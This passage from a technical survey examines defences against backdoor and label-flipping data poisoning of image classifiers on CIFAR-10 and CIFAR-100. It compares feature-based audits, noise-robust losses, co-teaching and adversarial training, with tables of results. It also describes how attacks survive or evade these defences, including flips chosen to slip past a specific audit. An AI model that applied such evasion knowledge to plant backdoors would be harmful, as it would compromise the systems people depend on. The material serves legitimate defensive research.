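| Image and label | Labels of the 20 neighbours | $d$ | Best class average | Own label's average | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, "truck" | 18 truck, 1 car, 1 deer | 0.10 | 0.80 (truck) | 0.80 | 0 |
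| Truck, "deer" | 18 truck, 1 car, 1 deer | 0.95 | 0.80 (truck) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dog, "cat" | 9 dog, 11 cat | 0.45 | 0.70 (dog) | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The truck is easy to detect with either score. The dog passes a neighbour audit that deletes images when most of their neighbours have a different label, perhaps because some of its "cat" neighbours are also dogs with flipped labels. The dog's prototype score is small but still stands out, since about 92% of the images in Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat dataset scored exactly zero.

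The fourth method, Confident Learning, uses predicted probabilities. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, obtain them by cross-validation: they split the data into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three. For each class $j$ they then compute a threshold, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on images labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_{\tilde{y}=j}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\tilde{y}=j}} \hat{p}_j(x).$$

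An image $x$ labelled $i$ counts as a probable $j$ if its predicted probability for class $j$, $\hat{p}_j(x)$, is at least that class's threshold, $t_j$. If several classes meet their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for cats. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a label error. If the probabilities are 0.7 for dog and 0.25 for cat, the image counts as neither, and the method does not flag it. The class-specific thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others.

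Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and FLIP breaks it by choosing individual images to mislabel. Cross-validation does not remove FLIP's influence, because each model still trains on about 1,125 of the 1,500 flipped labels.

### Changing only the features

Dey and Islam tested what makes an audit work by changing only the features and keeping the attack, the labels and the scores fixed. They took features from a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels and from two sizes of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. They did not train DINOv2 further. As a control, they used a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

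Detection was measured with AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour audit had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned network's features, 0.967 with the smaller DINOv2 and 0.995 with the control. AUPRC summarises what fraction of the flagged images are really flips as more of the ranking is flagged, starting from the top. It depends more on the top of the ranking than AUROC does, and guessing gives about 0.03 when 3% of labels are wrong.

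| Source of the features | Neighbour AUPRC: truck to deer | Dog to cat | Trimmed prototype AUPRC: truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, 22 million parameters | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, 87 million parameters | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels (control) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

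In the control, the same ResNet-32 gives excellent features when its labels are correct, so the damage must come from fitting the flipped labels, not from the network itself. Jha and colleagues had seen the same effect when studying the attack. As training went on, the features of the flipped images began to merge with those of the target class. By the end of training, a truck labelled as a deer has deer as its neighbours in feature space, so its label looks correct when compared with theirs.

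The poisoned network's loss is a slightly better audit signal than its features. On dog to cat, scoring by loss gave an AUPRC of 0.10, against 0.05 for the neighbour audit on the same network. Scoring by loss is still too weak to be much use.

### Clean images lost and backdoors left

Most earlier defences search the poisoned network's features. The strongest of them against FLIP is *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021). It reduces the features of a class to a few dimensions and estimates the mean and spread of the clean images using statistics that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned images easier to separate, and removes the images that stand out most. It removes 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, but a defender does not know how many were poisoned.

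SPECTRE does stop FLIP. In Jha and colleagues' tests with 1,500 flips and the wave trigger, it cut attack success to 1.7%, while two older methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, left it at 86% and 79%. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats one as suspicious, and spectral signatures looks for outliers along the direction in which the features vary most. Dey and Islam reproduced the SPECTRE result and then counted how many clean images each method deletes in order to catch 90% of the flips:

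| Audit | Clean images lost, truck to deer | Clean images lost, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototype on DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Loss of the assigned label | 14,382 | 29,393 |

"Never" means not even after deleting half of every class. The comparison puts SPECTRE at a slight disadvantage because it had to search all ten classes. When Dey and Islam gave it the target class in the dog-to-cat attack, it caught 83% of the flips but also removed 1,739 clean images, a result roughly similar to the prototype audit's.

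They also trained a new network on the images each audit kept. For the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, and the new network had an attack success rate of 1.0% and a clean accuracy of 90.9%. The prototype audit deleted 2,981 images, and attack success was 0.2% with a clean accuracy of 92.2%. The dog-to-cat attack was harder to defend against. Its success rate was 51.3% after SPECTRE and 24.3% after the prototype audit, which deleted 2,728 images.

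Even a perfect audit could only lower the attack's success rate to that of a network trained on correct labels, which Dey and Islam call the clean-label floor. On truck to deer, the success rate after the audit was indistinguishable from the 0.1% floor. On dog to cat, the floor is 6.1%, so the attack accounts for about 18 of the 24 percentage points that remained after the audit. The audit removed about four fifths of the backdoor's effect above that floor.

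The difference between the pairs seems to come from how much the classes overlap. For each ordered pair, Dey and Islam counted the source images that someone could relabel as the target class with no more than half of their neighbours disagreeing. The count was 0 for truck to deer, 265 for dog to cat, 82 for cat to dog and 72 for car to truck. The audit left attack success at about 24% on both of the last two pairs. It worked fully only where the count was zero, but that was a single pair, and the count did not predict how much of the attack would survive on the other three. Computing the count requires correct labels, so a defender cannot do it for a suspect dataset, though a rough idea of which classes look alike may serve the same purpose.

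### Two warnings about detection scores

An audit with a better detection score can leave a worse model. In this comparison every audit used the smaller DINOv2's features and deleted the same number of images:

| Audit | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | Attack success, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 0.4% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.2% |
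| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Neighbour similarity margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 51.3% |

On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype audit but left attack success 2.6 times as high. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, while deletion removes only the top few thousand, so an audit can rank most clean images correctly and still put too many of them above the flipped ones. Choosing by AUPRC would have selected the better audit here.

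Dey and Islam argue that AUPRC is also misleading, because the trimmed prototype audit has a higher AUPRC than the plain one but leaves slightly more of the dog-to-cat attack. This case is much weaker than the one against relying on AUROC, because the difference in the remaining attack is 2.7 points and the trimmed audit's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across training runs.

An attacker who knows which audit the defender will run may also be able to choose flips that it misses. When the attacker chose dog-to-cat flips to stay below the prototype score, the prototype audit found 1.4% of them, while the neighbour audit found 58.5%. The neighbour audit was also harder to evade. At the same setting, the attacker could place only 5 flips below its score, compared with 579 below the prototype score.

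Yet switching audits did not clearly make the model safer. In a further test, each audit deleted 5% of the data. The neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the label flips designed to evade the prototype audit, while the prototype audit caught 28.4%. After retraining, attack success was 22.2% with the neighbour audit and 24.2% with the prototype audit, a difference too small to be conclusive with three runs each. Either audit lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points, so even before deletion the stealthier attack was much weaker than the ordinary dog-to-cat attack, which succeeded 94.7% of the time.

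### Choosing the features, the score and the cut

The choice of features matters most. They should come from a model that has never trained on the suspect labels and that already separates the kinds of input in the dataset. For text, Zhu and colleagues suggest features from BERT, a pretrained language model, although the FLIP experiments cover only images. A larger encoder helps most when classes look alike. On Dey and Islam's hardware, the smaller DINOv2 processed the 50,000 images in under five minutes, compared with 56 minutes to train the classifier. SPECTRE, by contrast, needs a full extra training run before it can score anything.

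A public encoder may itself contain a backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a web dataset of captioned images, and in a popular open model trained on it. An encoder that responds to the attacker's trigger could mislead an audit only if the training images contain that trigger, which they do not in a label-only attack.

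With frozen features, the score should compare each image with its label. Activation clustering ignores labels within a class and looks for structure that the poisoned network created. Switching it to DINOv2 features cut its AUROC inside the target class from 0.903 to 0.122 on the dog-to-cat pair. Among the scores that use labels, the trimmed prototype is the best first choice against an attacker who has not planned for it. It has no $k$ to tune, and none of the rules Dey and Islam tried for choosing $k$ worked well on both pairs they tested.

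A defender could also combine scores. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) first checks each example's neighbours, then uses a classifier trained on the examples that look clean. If the classifier predicts the same label that the neighbour check flagged, the label is treated as clean. This should save hard clean examples, but it also helps an attacker, because a flipped label needs to pass only one of the two checks. A cautious defender could instead delete every example that either check flags, though this would also remove more clean data.

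The hardest choice is how much to delete, because reaching the 90% figures above requires knowing which labels are wrong. For the neighbour audit, a natural rule is to delete an image when more than half its neighbours have a different label. This caught 91.3% of the truck-to-deer flips but only 67.7% of the dog-to-cat flips. Otsu's method, which sets the threshold that best divides the scores into two groups, caught 95.7% of the dog-to-cat flips but deleted 5,917 images instead of 2,728. Nobody has reported how a network behaves when trained after that larger deletion.

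The 0.5 cutoff does not work for prototype scores, which are much lower. In the dog-to-cat attack, it would have flagged three images. Dey and Islam instead deleted the images with the highest prototype scores, removing as many as the neighbour rule had flagged. A practitioner can do the same.

An audit can catch most of the flipped labels and still leave a working backdoor. If it catches 80% of 1,500 flips, 300 remain, and FLIP reached 54.9% attack success with only its best 300 flips. The remaining flips will usually not be the best 300, but the auditor can't tell from recall alone whether the backdoor is gone. It makes sense to have a person look through the flagged images as well. A truck labelled "deer" is obviously wrong, and many errors between two classes that people seldom confuse would suggest an attack more than carelessness.

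### Limits of the evidence

Dey and Islam's results all come from CIFAR-10, with one network, four class pairs and 1,500 flipped labels, and they base all their claims on one trigger. They also tried a small corner patch. It worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues reported for patches in all four corners, so they drew no conclusions from it.

DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier on its features gets 96.3% of the images right. Medical scans or satellite pictures with similar features might not belong to the same class, and the audit could then flag many clean images. Nobody has run this comparison on such data.

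These experiments also had almost no label errors besides the flips. In a dataset with the 9% error rate that Wei and colleagues found after majority voting, about 4,500 accidental errors would rank alongside the 1,500 flips and make neighbours and class averages less reliable. The audit would still improve the data, but it would have to delete far more of it to remove the attack.

Newer label-only attacks may leave fewer wrong labels for an audit to find. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a trigger from features that already occur in the images. The network can then learn the backdoor from very few wrong labels, and clean accuracy falls by less than 1%. Dey and Islam did not test their audits against this attack.

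### When the image carries a trigger

The same audits should catch much dirty-label poison, because an encoder that has never learned the trigger should still embed an image of a truck with a small sticker near images of other trucks. Hayase and colleagues note that a person who sees both the image and the label can easily spot such an example.

The trigger creates a new way for an audit to fail. If it changes the features strongly, poisoned images, which all have the same label, may become one another's neighbours. Once 11 of an image's 20 neighbours are also poisoned, its disagreement score is at most 0.45 and the usual rule keeps it. At 5% poison, the poisoned images also make up a third of the target class, more than the trimmed prototype audit discards. Poisoned images could therefore be harder to detect with a conspicuous trigger at a high poisoning rate than with a faint trigger.

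*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. The audit score for each image is the loss of its assigned label under CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million captioned images that can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. With BadNets, the mislabelled poisoned images score high. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the full defence cut attack success from 93.8% to 0.0% for BadNets, from 99.8% to 0.0% for Blend, from 96.9% to 0.3% for WaNet and from 99.2% to 0.5% for FLIP.

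Those figures overstate what an audit alone would achieve. After splitting the data, the defence retrains the suspect network on the images that look clean, trains it away from the labels of the flagged ones, and pulls its predictions on them towards CLIP's. It reduced attack success to 0.7% even with a CLIP model that was right only 7.5% of the time, so some of the reduction probably comes from the retraining rather than the label check.

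Xu and colleagues add a second score to catch clean-label poison, which passes any label check. The score is the suspect network's loss after five epochs, and they flag images where it is unusually low.

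## Training with noise-robust losses and co-teaching

An audit needs a separate source of features and a decision about how many images to delete. Many practitioners would first try the simpler option of running a training method that handles ordinary label noise well, unchanged, on the suspect dataset. Noise-robust losses limit the influence of examples whose labels have a low probability under the current network, while co-teaching leaves such examples out of each training step. With either method, how much a poisoned image affects training depends mostly on $p$, the probability that the current network gives to the image's label.

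### Two noise-robust losses

Cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the given label, has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels with very low $p$ can dominate a training step. Mean absolute error, $1-p$, never exceeds 1. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) cites proofs that mean absolute error is robust to label noise, but networks trained with it learn very slowly. In Li and colleagues' work on Dynamics-Aware Loss, a network trained with it on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise fitted fewer than 10% of the training labels, whether correct or incorrect.

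Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two:

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at $q=1$ it is mean absolute error. Its effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta\, p, \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{GCE}} = -p^{\,q-1}\nabla_\theta\, p = p^{\,q}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}.$$

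Generalized cross-entropy therefore multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$. The table gives this factor for the two values of $q$ that worked best for Li and colleagues, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10.

| Probability of the label, $p$ | Factor at $q=0.7$ | Factor at $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
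| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Symmetric cross-entropy adds the two older losses together with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -\alpha \log p + \beta\,(1-p).$$

The loss gets its name from its second term, which is, up to a constant, cross-entropy with the label and the prediction swapped. This loss multiplies the ordinary cross-entropy gradient by $\alpha + \beta p$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is 0.11 at $p=0.01$ and 1.09 at $p=0.99$. It never falls below $\alpha$, so an unlikely label always keeps some influence, whereas under generalized cross-entropy that influence shrinks towards zero.

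Generalized cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy both handle many kinds of label noise well. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, Li and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 90.7% with generalized cross-entropy and 89.2% with symmetric cross-entropy, compared with 83.3% with plain cross-entropy. With 40% asymmetric noise, however, generalized cross-entropy reached only 58.8%, while plain cross-entropy reached 75.0% and symmetric cross-entropy reached 77.4%. In asymmetric noise, mislabeled examples from the same class all get the same wrong label, as they do in a dirty-label backdoor.

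### Poison learned late and poison learned early

A noise-robust loss can stop a weak backdoor from forming by shrinking the gradients from poisoned images. Suppose a network has already learned what trucks look like, and gives the label "bird" a probability of 0.01 for a truck with the trigger sticker. With $q=0.9$, the gradient from that image is 0.016 times as large as it would be under cross-entropy, so a hundred such images together affect the weights about as much as 1.6 normally would.

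If the network has learned the trigger first, $p$ is about 0.99 for the same image and the factor is 0.99. A hard clean image with $p=0.1$ keeps 13% of its gradient, so the loss reduces the influence of hard clean images and leaves that of poisoned ones almost intact. A well-fitted image produces little gradient under either loss, but if other examples begin to weaken the trigger's link with "bird", the poisoned images counteract this with nearly their full gradient.

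Generalized cross-entropy does not prevent the network from learning the trigger first. At the start of training on ten classes, $p$ is about 0.1 for every image, so the loss multiplies every gradient by the same factor of 0.13. In the worked example on the order of learning, the initial pushes would therefore keep their ranking, and a trigger on 5% of the images would still be among the first things the network learns.

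The theory behind the loss also offers little protection. Let $r_c(x)$ be the probability that a training example with input $x$ has the label $c$. Li and colleagues prove that, for $q$ below 1 and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction that minimises generalized cross-entropy is

$$f_c(x) = \frac{r_c(x)^{1/(1-q)}}{\sum_j r_j(x)^{1/(1-q)}}.$$

At $q=0.9$ the exponent is 10, so the loss greatly exaggerates the majority label. If 5.6% of trucks were labelled "bird" at random and the rest were labelled correctly, the network would ideally give "bird" a probability of about $5\times10^{-13}$. A 5% dirty-label attack relabels the same share of trucks, but a network that can detect the sticker can tell them apart from the others. Every image with the sticker is labelled "bird", so $r_{\text{bird}}(x)=1$ and the ideal prediction is "bird" for any $q$. The backdoored classifier therefore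 minimises the loss, and the defence works only if training fails to reach it.

An older approach corrects the loss with the noise transition matrix, and it has the same weakness. The network predicts the true class, and the matrix $T$ converts that prediction into a probability for the label in the dataset, which gives the loss $-\log\sum_i T_{i\tilde{y}}\,p_i(x)$. Under a 5% attack, $T_{\text{truck},\text{bird}}$ is about 0.056. For a triggered truck labelled "bird", the loss is 2.9 if the network predicts "truck" and zero if it predicts "bird". The correction reduces the loss for predicting "truck", but the network can still lower its loss by learning the trigger.

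### The Dynamics-Aware Loss test

Li and colleagues based Dynamics-Aware Loss on the observation that networks usually fit wrong labels late in training. The loss is generalized cross-entropy with a $q$ that rises steadily during training, from 0.8 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6 to 1.5 on CIFAR-100. At $q=1.5$, an example whose label has predicted probability $p=0.01$ contributes a thousandth of the gradient it would under ordinary cross-entropy. Once $q$ passes 1, the method gradually adds a second term, proportional to $-\log \max_c p_c(x)$, which counteracts underfitting by making the network more confident in the class it already predicts.

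The backdoor test used 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the dataset), with a local trigger and a global one. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Dynamics-Aware Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, local | 99.91% | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, global | 68.16% | 38.55% | 29.50% |
| CIFAR-100, local | 96.07% | 98.84% | 0.40% |
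| CIFAR-100, global | 49.36% | 29.45% | 16.95% |

The robust losses reduce clean accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two to three on CIFAR-100. For the local trigger on CIFAR-10, the protection is well worth the drop in accuracy and requires changing only one line of code.

The failure of generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 shows that this protection can be fragile. Two differences from CIFAR-10 probably contributed. The best $q$ for CIFAR-100 is lower, so unlikely labels keep more influence. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so 100 poisoned images have more influence relative to the ordinary features. By the formula in the earlier worked example, a perfect class feature starts with 50 times the trigger's push on CIFAR-10, but only 5 times on CIFAR-100.

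Dynamics-Aware Loss stopped the same attack. If Li and colleagues used their usual settings, its $q$ was below 0.7 for the first 17 of 150 epochs, so it was more permissive than generalized cross-entropy during that time. If the network had learned the trigger that early, Dynamics-Aware Loss should have offered less protection than generalized cross-entropy, but it offered more. The backdoor therefore probably formed later, as Li and colleagues argued.

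The results for the global trigger are harder to interpret. It was less effective than the local trigger against cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-10 more than a third of its effect remained with either robust loss. Ordinary confusion between classes does not explain this remaining success, because Li and colleagues excluded test images that the network assigned to the target class before they added the trigger. However, a pattern over a whole image could also push a clean network towards the target class, and they report no results for a network trained without poison.

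All these results come from a single, very low poisoning rate, at which the model learns ordinary features well before it learns the trigger. At a 5% rate, it might learn the trigger just as early. The test also left out symmetric cross-entropy, clean-label attacks and attackers who know which loss the defender will use. The results are good evidence that a noise-robust loss can stop some weak backdoors, but they don't show whether it can stop strong ones.

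### How co-teaching selects examples

Small-loss selection takes the same idea further by giving suspicious examples no weight. In its basic form, a network computes the loss on each example in a batch, discards the fraction with the highest loss and trains on the rest. This reinforces the network's mistakes, because once it has memorised a wrong label, the loss on that example is low and the network keeps selecting it.

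*Co-teaching* (2018) addresses this with two networks that select examples for each other. The defender chooses a final discard rate $\tau$, usually an estimate of the noise rate, and a number of epochs $T_k$ over which to reach it. Training then goes as follows:

1. Start two networks, A and B, with the same design but different random weights.
2. In epoch $T$, set the discard rate to $\tau\min(T/T_k,\,1)$. It starts near zero because the losses of untrained networks say little about which labels are wrong.
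3. For each batch, have both networks compute the loss on every example, and let each of them mark the examples with the lowest loss as probably clean.
4. Update A on the examples that B marked, and B on the examples that A marked.

Co-teaching raises its discard rate gradually, which favours strong backdoors. With $\tau = 5\%$ and $T_k = 10$, it discards 0.5% of the examples in the first epoch and 1% in the second. The network may learn the trigger before co-teaching discards a useful number of examples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, networks learned the trigger within two epochs for most of the attacks.

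For example, a batch of 128 images with 5% poison contains about six poisoned images. The discard rate has reached 5%, so each network discards six images. The losses below are invented but plausible.

| Group | Images | Loss if the network has learned the trigger | Loss if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 112 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard clean | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Poisoned | 6 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

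If the network has not learned the trigger, it discards the six poisoned images, as intended. If it has learned the trigger, it discards six hard clean images and keeps every poisoned one, so the poison's share of the batch rises slightly, from 4.7% to 4.9%. A higher discard rate makes this worse. At 20%, the network would discard all ten hard clean images and 16 easy ones, and the poison would make up 5.9% of what remained, while at 50% the poison's share would be double the original 4.7%.

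Selection within batches has another weakness, even against a trigger the network has not learned. The number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch, and about 46% of randomly drawn batches would contain more than six. If each network always discarded exactly six images per batch, roughly 18% of the poisoned images would get through in each epoch, even with a perfect ranking. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 2,500 poisoned, around 460 poisoned images would get through, and they would differ from epoch to epoch. Discarding 10% of each batch would stop nearly all of them but would also remove more clean images. Ranking the whole dataset once per epoch would avoid the problem.

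### Why a second network adds little

Training two networks helps with random label errors because the networks make different mistakes. The errors a network memorises first depend partly on its starting weights and batch order. If network A has memorised a mislabelled dog image, network B probably has not, so B gives that image a high loss and leaves it out of A's next update.

A strong trigger removes this difference because it is a simple pattern that many examples share, and networks tend to learn such patterns from almost any starting point. The poisoned images will therefore have a low loss in both networks at about the same time, and each network will pass them to the other. JoCoR, a later method, may be even more vulnerable because it trains two networks together and selects examples on which the loss is low and the networks' predictions agree. Two networks that have learned the same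 trigger will make almost identical predictions on the poisoned images.

A second network could still be useful if something kept it from learning the trigger. Different features or labels might do that, but different starting weights would not. For instance, *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) does more than train two networks on the same suspect labels. It first retrains a model on the outputs of an ordinary training run to reduce the harm from the poisoned data, then adds mutual learning.

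Small-loss selection also tends to favour the most common label, and a dirty-label attack makes the target label more common. *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an extreme case of ordinary label noise, in which 27,634 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images had the same label. After a short warm-up, most of the images that the network ranked as cleanest had that label. A 5% backdoor attack creates a milder imbalance.

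Their remedy is to select the best-fitting images separately within each class, with a larger quota for classes that the network fits well. This could help against a weak backdoor, because the poisoned images would make up a third of the target class and would be ranked against genuine bird images. It could backfire against a strong backdoor, because the poisoned images would improve the target class's average fit, which would raise its quota, and would then be selected first. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, since their poisons lower a model's general accuracy rather than plant a trigger.

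Nobody appears to have published a test of co-teaching or JoCoR itself against backdoor attacks. Li and colleagues combined each with Dynamics-Aware Loss, but measured only accuracy under ordinary label noise. The case against co-teaching therefore rests on how it selects examples and on tests of the single-network version.

### The first direct test

Those tests come from the work that Liu and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2022 conference. Liu (2022), in *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks under Data Corruption*, sets it out in full. He ran three noisy-label methods on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

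- **Self-paced learning** is small-loss selection with one network.
- **Provable Robust Learning (PRL)** also discards part of each batch, but it ranks examples by the distance between the network's full list of class probabilities and the label.
- **Bootstrap** discards nothing and replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the network's own prediction.

PRL's ranking can separate some examples that cross-entropy ranks equally. Suppose the network gives the labels of two images the same probability, $p=0.3$. For the first image, it puts the remaining 0.7 on a single other class, and for the second, it spreads the 0.7 evenly over nine classes. Cross-entropy is 1.2 for both, but the squared distance that PRL uses is 0.98 for the first and 0.54 for the second. PRL therefore discards the first image before the second. When the network confidently predicts a different class, the image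 is more likely to be mislabeled than to be a hard clean example.

One trigger was a small checkerboard patch in the corner, and the other was a faint layer of fixed random noise over the whole image. The poisoning rates were 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, far above the 1% to 5% that is usual in backdoor research. The attack had several target classes, so the poisoned images did not all share one false label. Liu therefore reports accuracy on triggered test images, measured against their true classes. A higher number is better for the defender, unlike with attack success.

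These are his CIFAR-10 results at the lowest and highest poisoning rates. The last three rows include adversarial training, which the next part explains.

| Method | Patch, 15% | Patch, 45% | Blend, 15% | Blend, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Bootstrap | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Small-loss selection | 34.6% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| PRL | 81.7% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
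| Adversarial training alone | 66.6% | 51.3% | 65.2% | 34.7% |
| Small-loss selection, with minimax step | 77.6% | 14.0% | 74.8% | 35.1% |
| PRL, with minimax step | 80.2% | 58.9% | 79.7% | 49.9% |

The methods mostly failed when used without changes. Bootstrap did no better than ordinary training. Small-loss selection helped a little, but the model still misclassified most triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was about 76% to 77% at 15% poison, so it had learned the ordinary task reasonably well, and its low accuracy on triggered images was due to the trigger.

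PRL is the exception. At 15% poison it defeated the patch attack, with 81.7% accuracy on triggered images and 82.1% on clean ones. Against the blended trigger at the same rate, its accuracy on triggered images was only 6.4%. Against the patch at 25% poison it averaged 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so its success seems to have depended heavily on chance. Testing PRL only against the patch at 15% would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

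Using several target classes should, if anything, have made small-loss selection easier. If the false labels are spread evenly over ten classes, the trigger alone does not predict any of them, and its initial push towards each class is $0.1\times0.9 - 0.9\times0.1 = 0$. The network has to learn which label the trigger indicates for each kind of object, which should take longer than learning "sticker means bird". But 15% is a high poisoning rate, and at 45% even label noise of this kind without a trigger would be hard to handle.

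*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports similarly uneven results for eight existing robust-training defences, which fail completely on at least one type of attack.

### Adding a minimax step

Liu's remedy treats a backdoor as two problems: a false label and a small change to the input. The noisy-label method is meant to deal with the label. For the input, he adds adversarial training, which means training on images altered to make the network's task as hard as possible. If $\tau$ now stands for the largest change allowed, the aim is to solve

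$$\min_f \max_{\lVert c\rVert \le \tau} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i + c),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner part looks for the single small change $c$ that raises the average loss most, and the outer part trains the network to classify correctly despite it. Since the real trigger is unknown, the network prepares for the worst one of that size. The true labels $y_i$ are also unknown, so the noisy-label method has to stand in for them. For each batch of $m$ images, the procedure has three steps:

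1. Rank the images with the noisy-label method and keep the best-fitting ones. The fraction to discard is the defender's estimate of the poisoning rate.
2. For each image kept, find whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. Add up the signs and scale them to get the change to the input:

$$c = \frac{\tau}{m}\sum_{\text{kept}} \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),\tilde{y})\big).$$

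3. Add $c$ to every image in the batch, select the best-fitting images again, and update the network on those.

With PRL, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 6.4% to 79.7% for the blended trigger at 15% poison. Clean accuracy was 80.1%, about five points below ordinary training. At 35% poison, the combination still reached 75.0% for the patch and 73.2% for the blend. Small-loss selection improved much less reliably, rising only from 10.9% to 22.2% for the patch at 25% poison.

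Much of the gain comes from the adversarial training. Without any noisy-label method, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 2.1% to 66.6% for the patch at 15%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 66.8%. Adding PRL raised accuracy on triggered images by about 14 more points and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy.

Liu also tested where in the procedure PRL matters. When he used it only to choose the images that determine $c$, and trained on every image in the batch, accuracy on triggered images was 80.8% for the patch at 15% poison and 67.9% at 45%, the latter higher than with the full method. When he used PRL only to choose which images to train on, accuracy was 2.8% and 2.2%. Keeping false labels out of the weight updates, the usual purpose of a noisy-label method, therefore contributed almost nothing against the patch.

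This may be because, once a backdoor begins to form, the trigger is a small change that greatly raises the loss on clean images. A $c$ computed from clean images should then resemble the trigger. Adding it to the whole batch puts something like the trigger on many correctly labelled images, which weakens the trigger's link with the false labels. Poisoned images would spoil the calculation of $c$, because their loss rises when the trigger disappears.

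The method has a theoretical guarantee, though a loose one. Let $R_t$ be the expected loss on triggered inputs and $R_c$ the training loss on the poisoned inputs with the change $c$ and their correct labels. If $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the input, then with high probability

$$R_t \le R_c + K(2\tau + \epsilon\tau) + \Gamma.$$

The bound contains $2\tau$ because the real trigger and $c$ can differ by at most twice the allowed size, and $\epsilon\tau$ because a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training inputs already contain the trigger. $\Gamma$ covers the usual gap between training and test data. The bound applies only when the trigger is no larger than $\tau$, which Liu set to 0.05. A black-and-white patch changes some pixels by much more than that, so the guarantee does not cover one of the two attacks in his experiments, although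 the method worked against it.

The size and type of change used in adversarial training could matter a great deal against other attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poisons that spoil a whole dataset. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel gave 78.6% clean accuracy when the poison also used such changes, but 10.0% when the poison limited the total size of the change instead. Adversarial training with a limit on the total size gave 77.2% on the total-size poison and 41.1% on the per-pixel one. A defender who has to guess the form of a backdoor trigger faces the same difficulty, although these poisons were not backdoors. Liu's experiments cover only fixed triggers added to the image, and leave out warps such as WaNet and triggers that differ from image to image.

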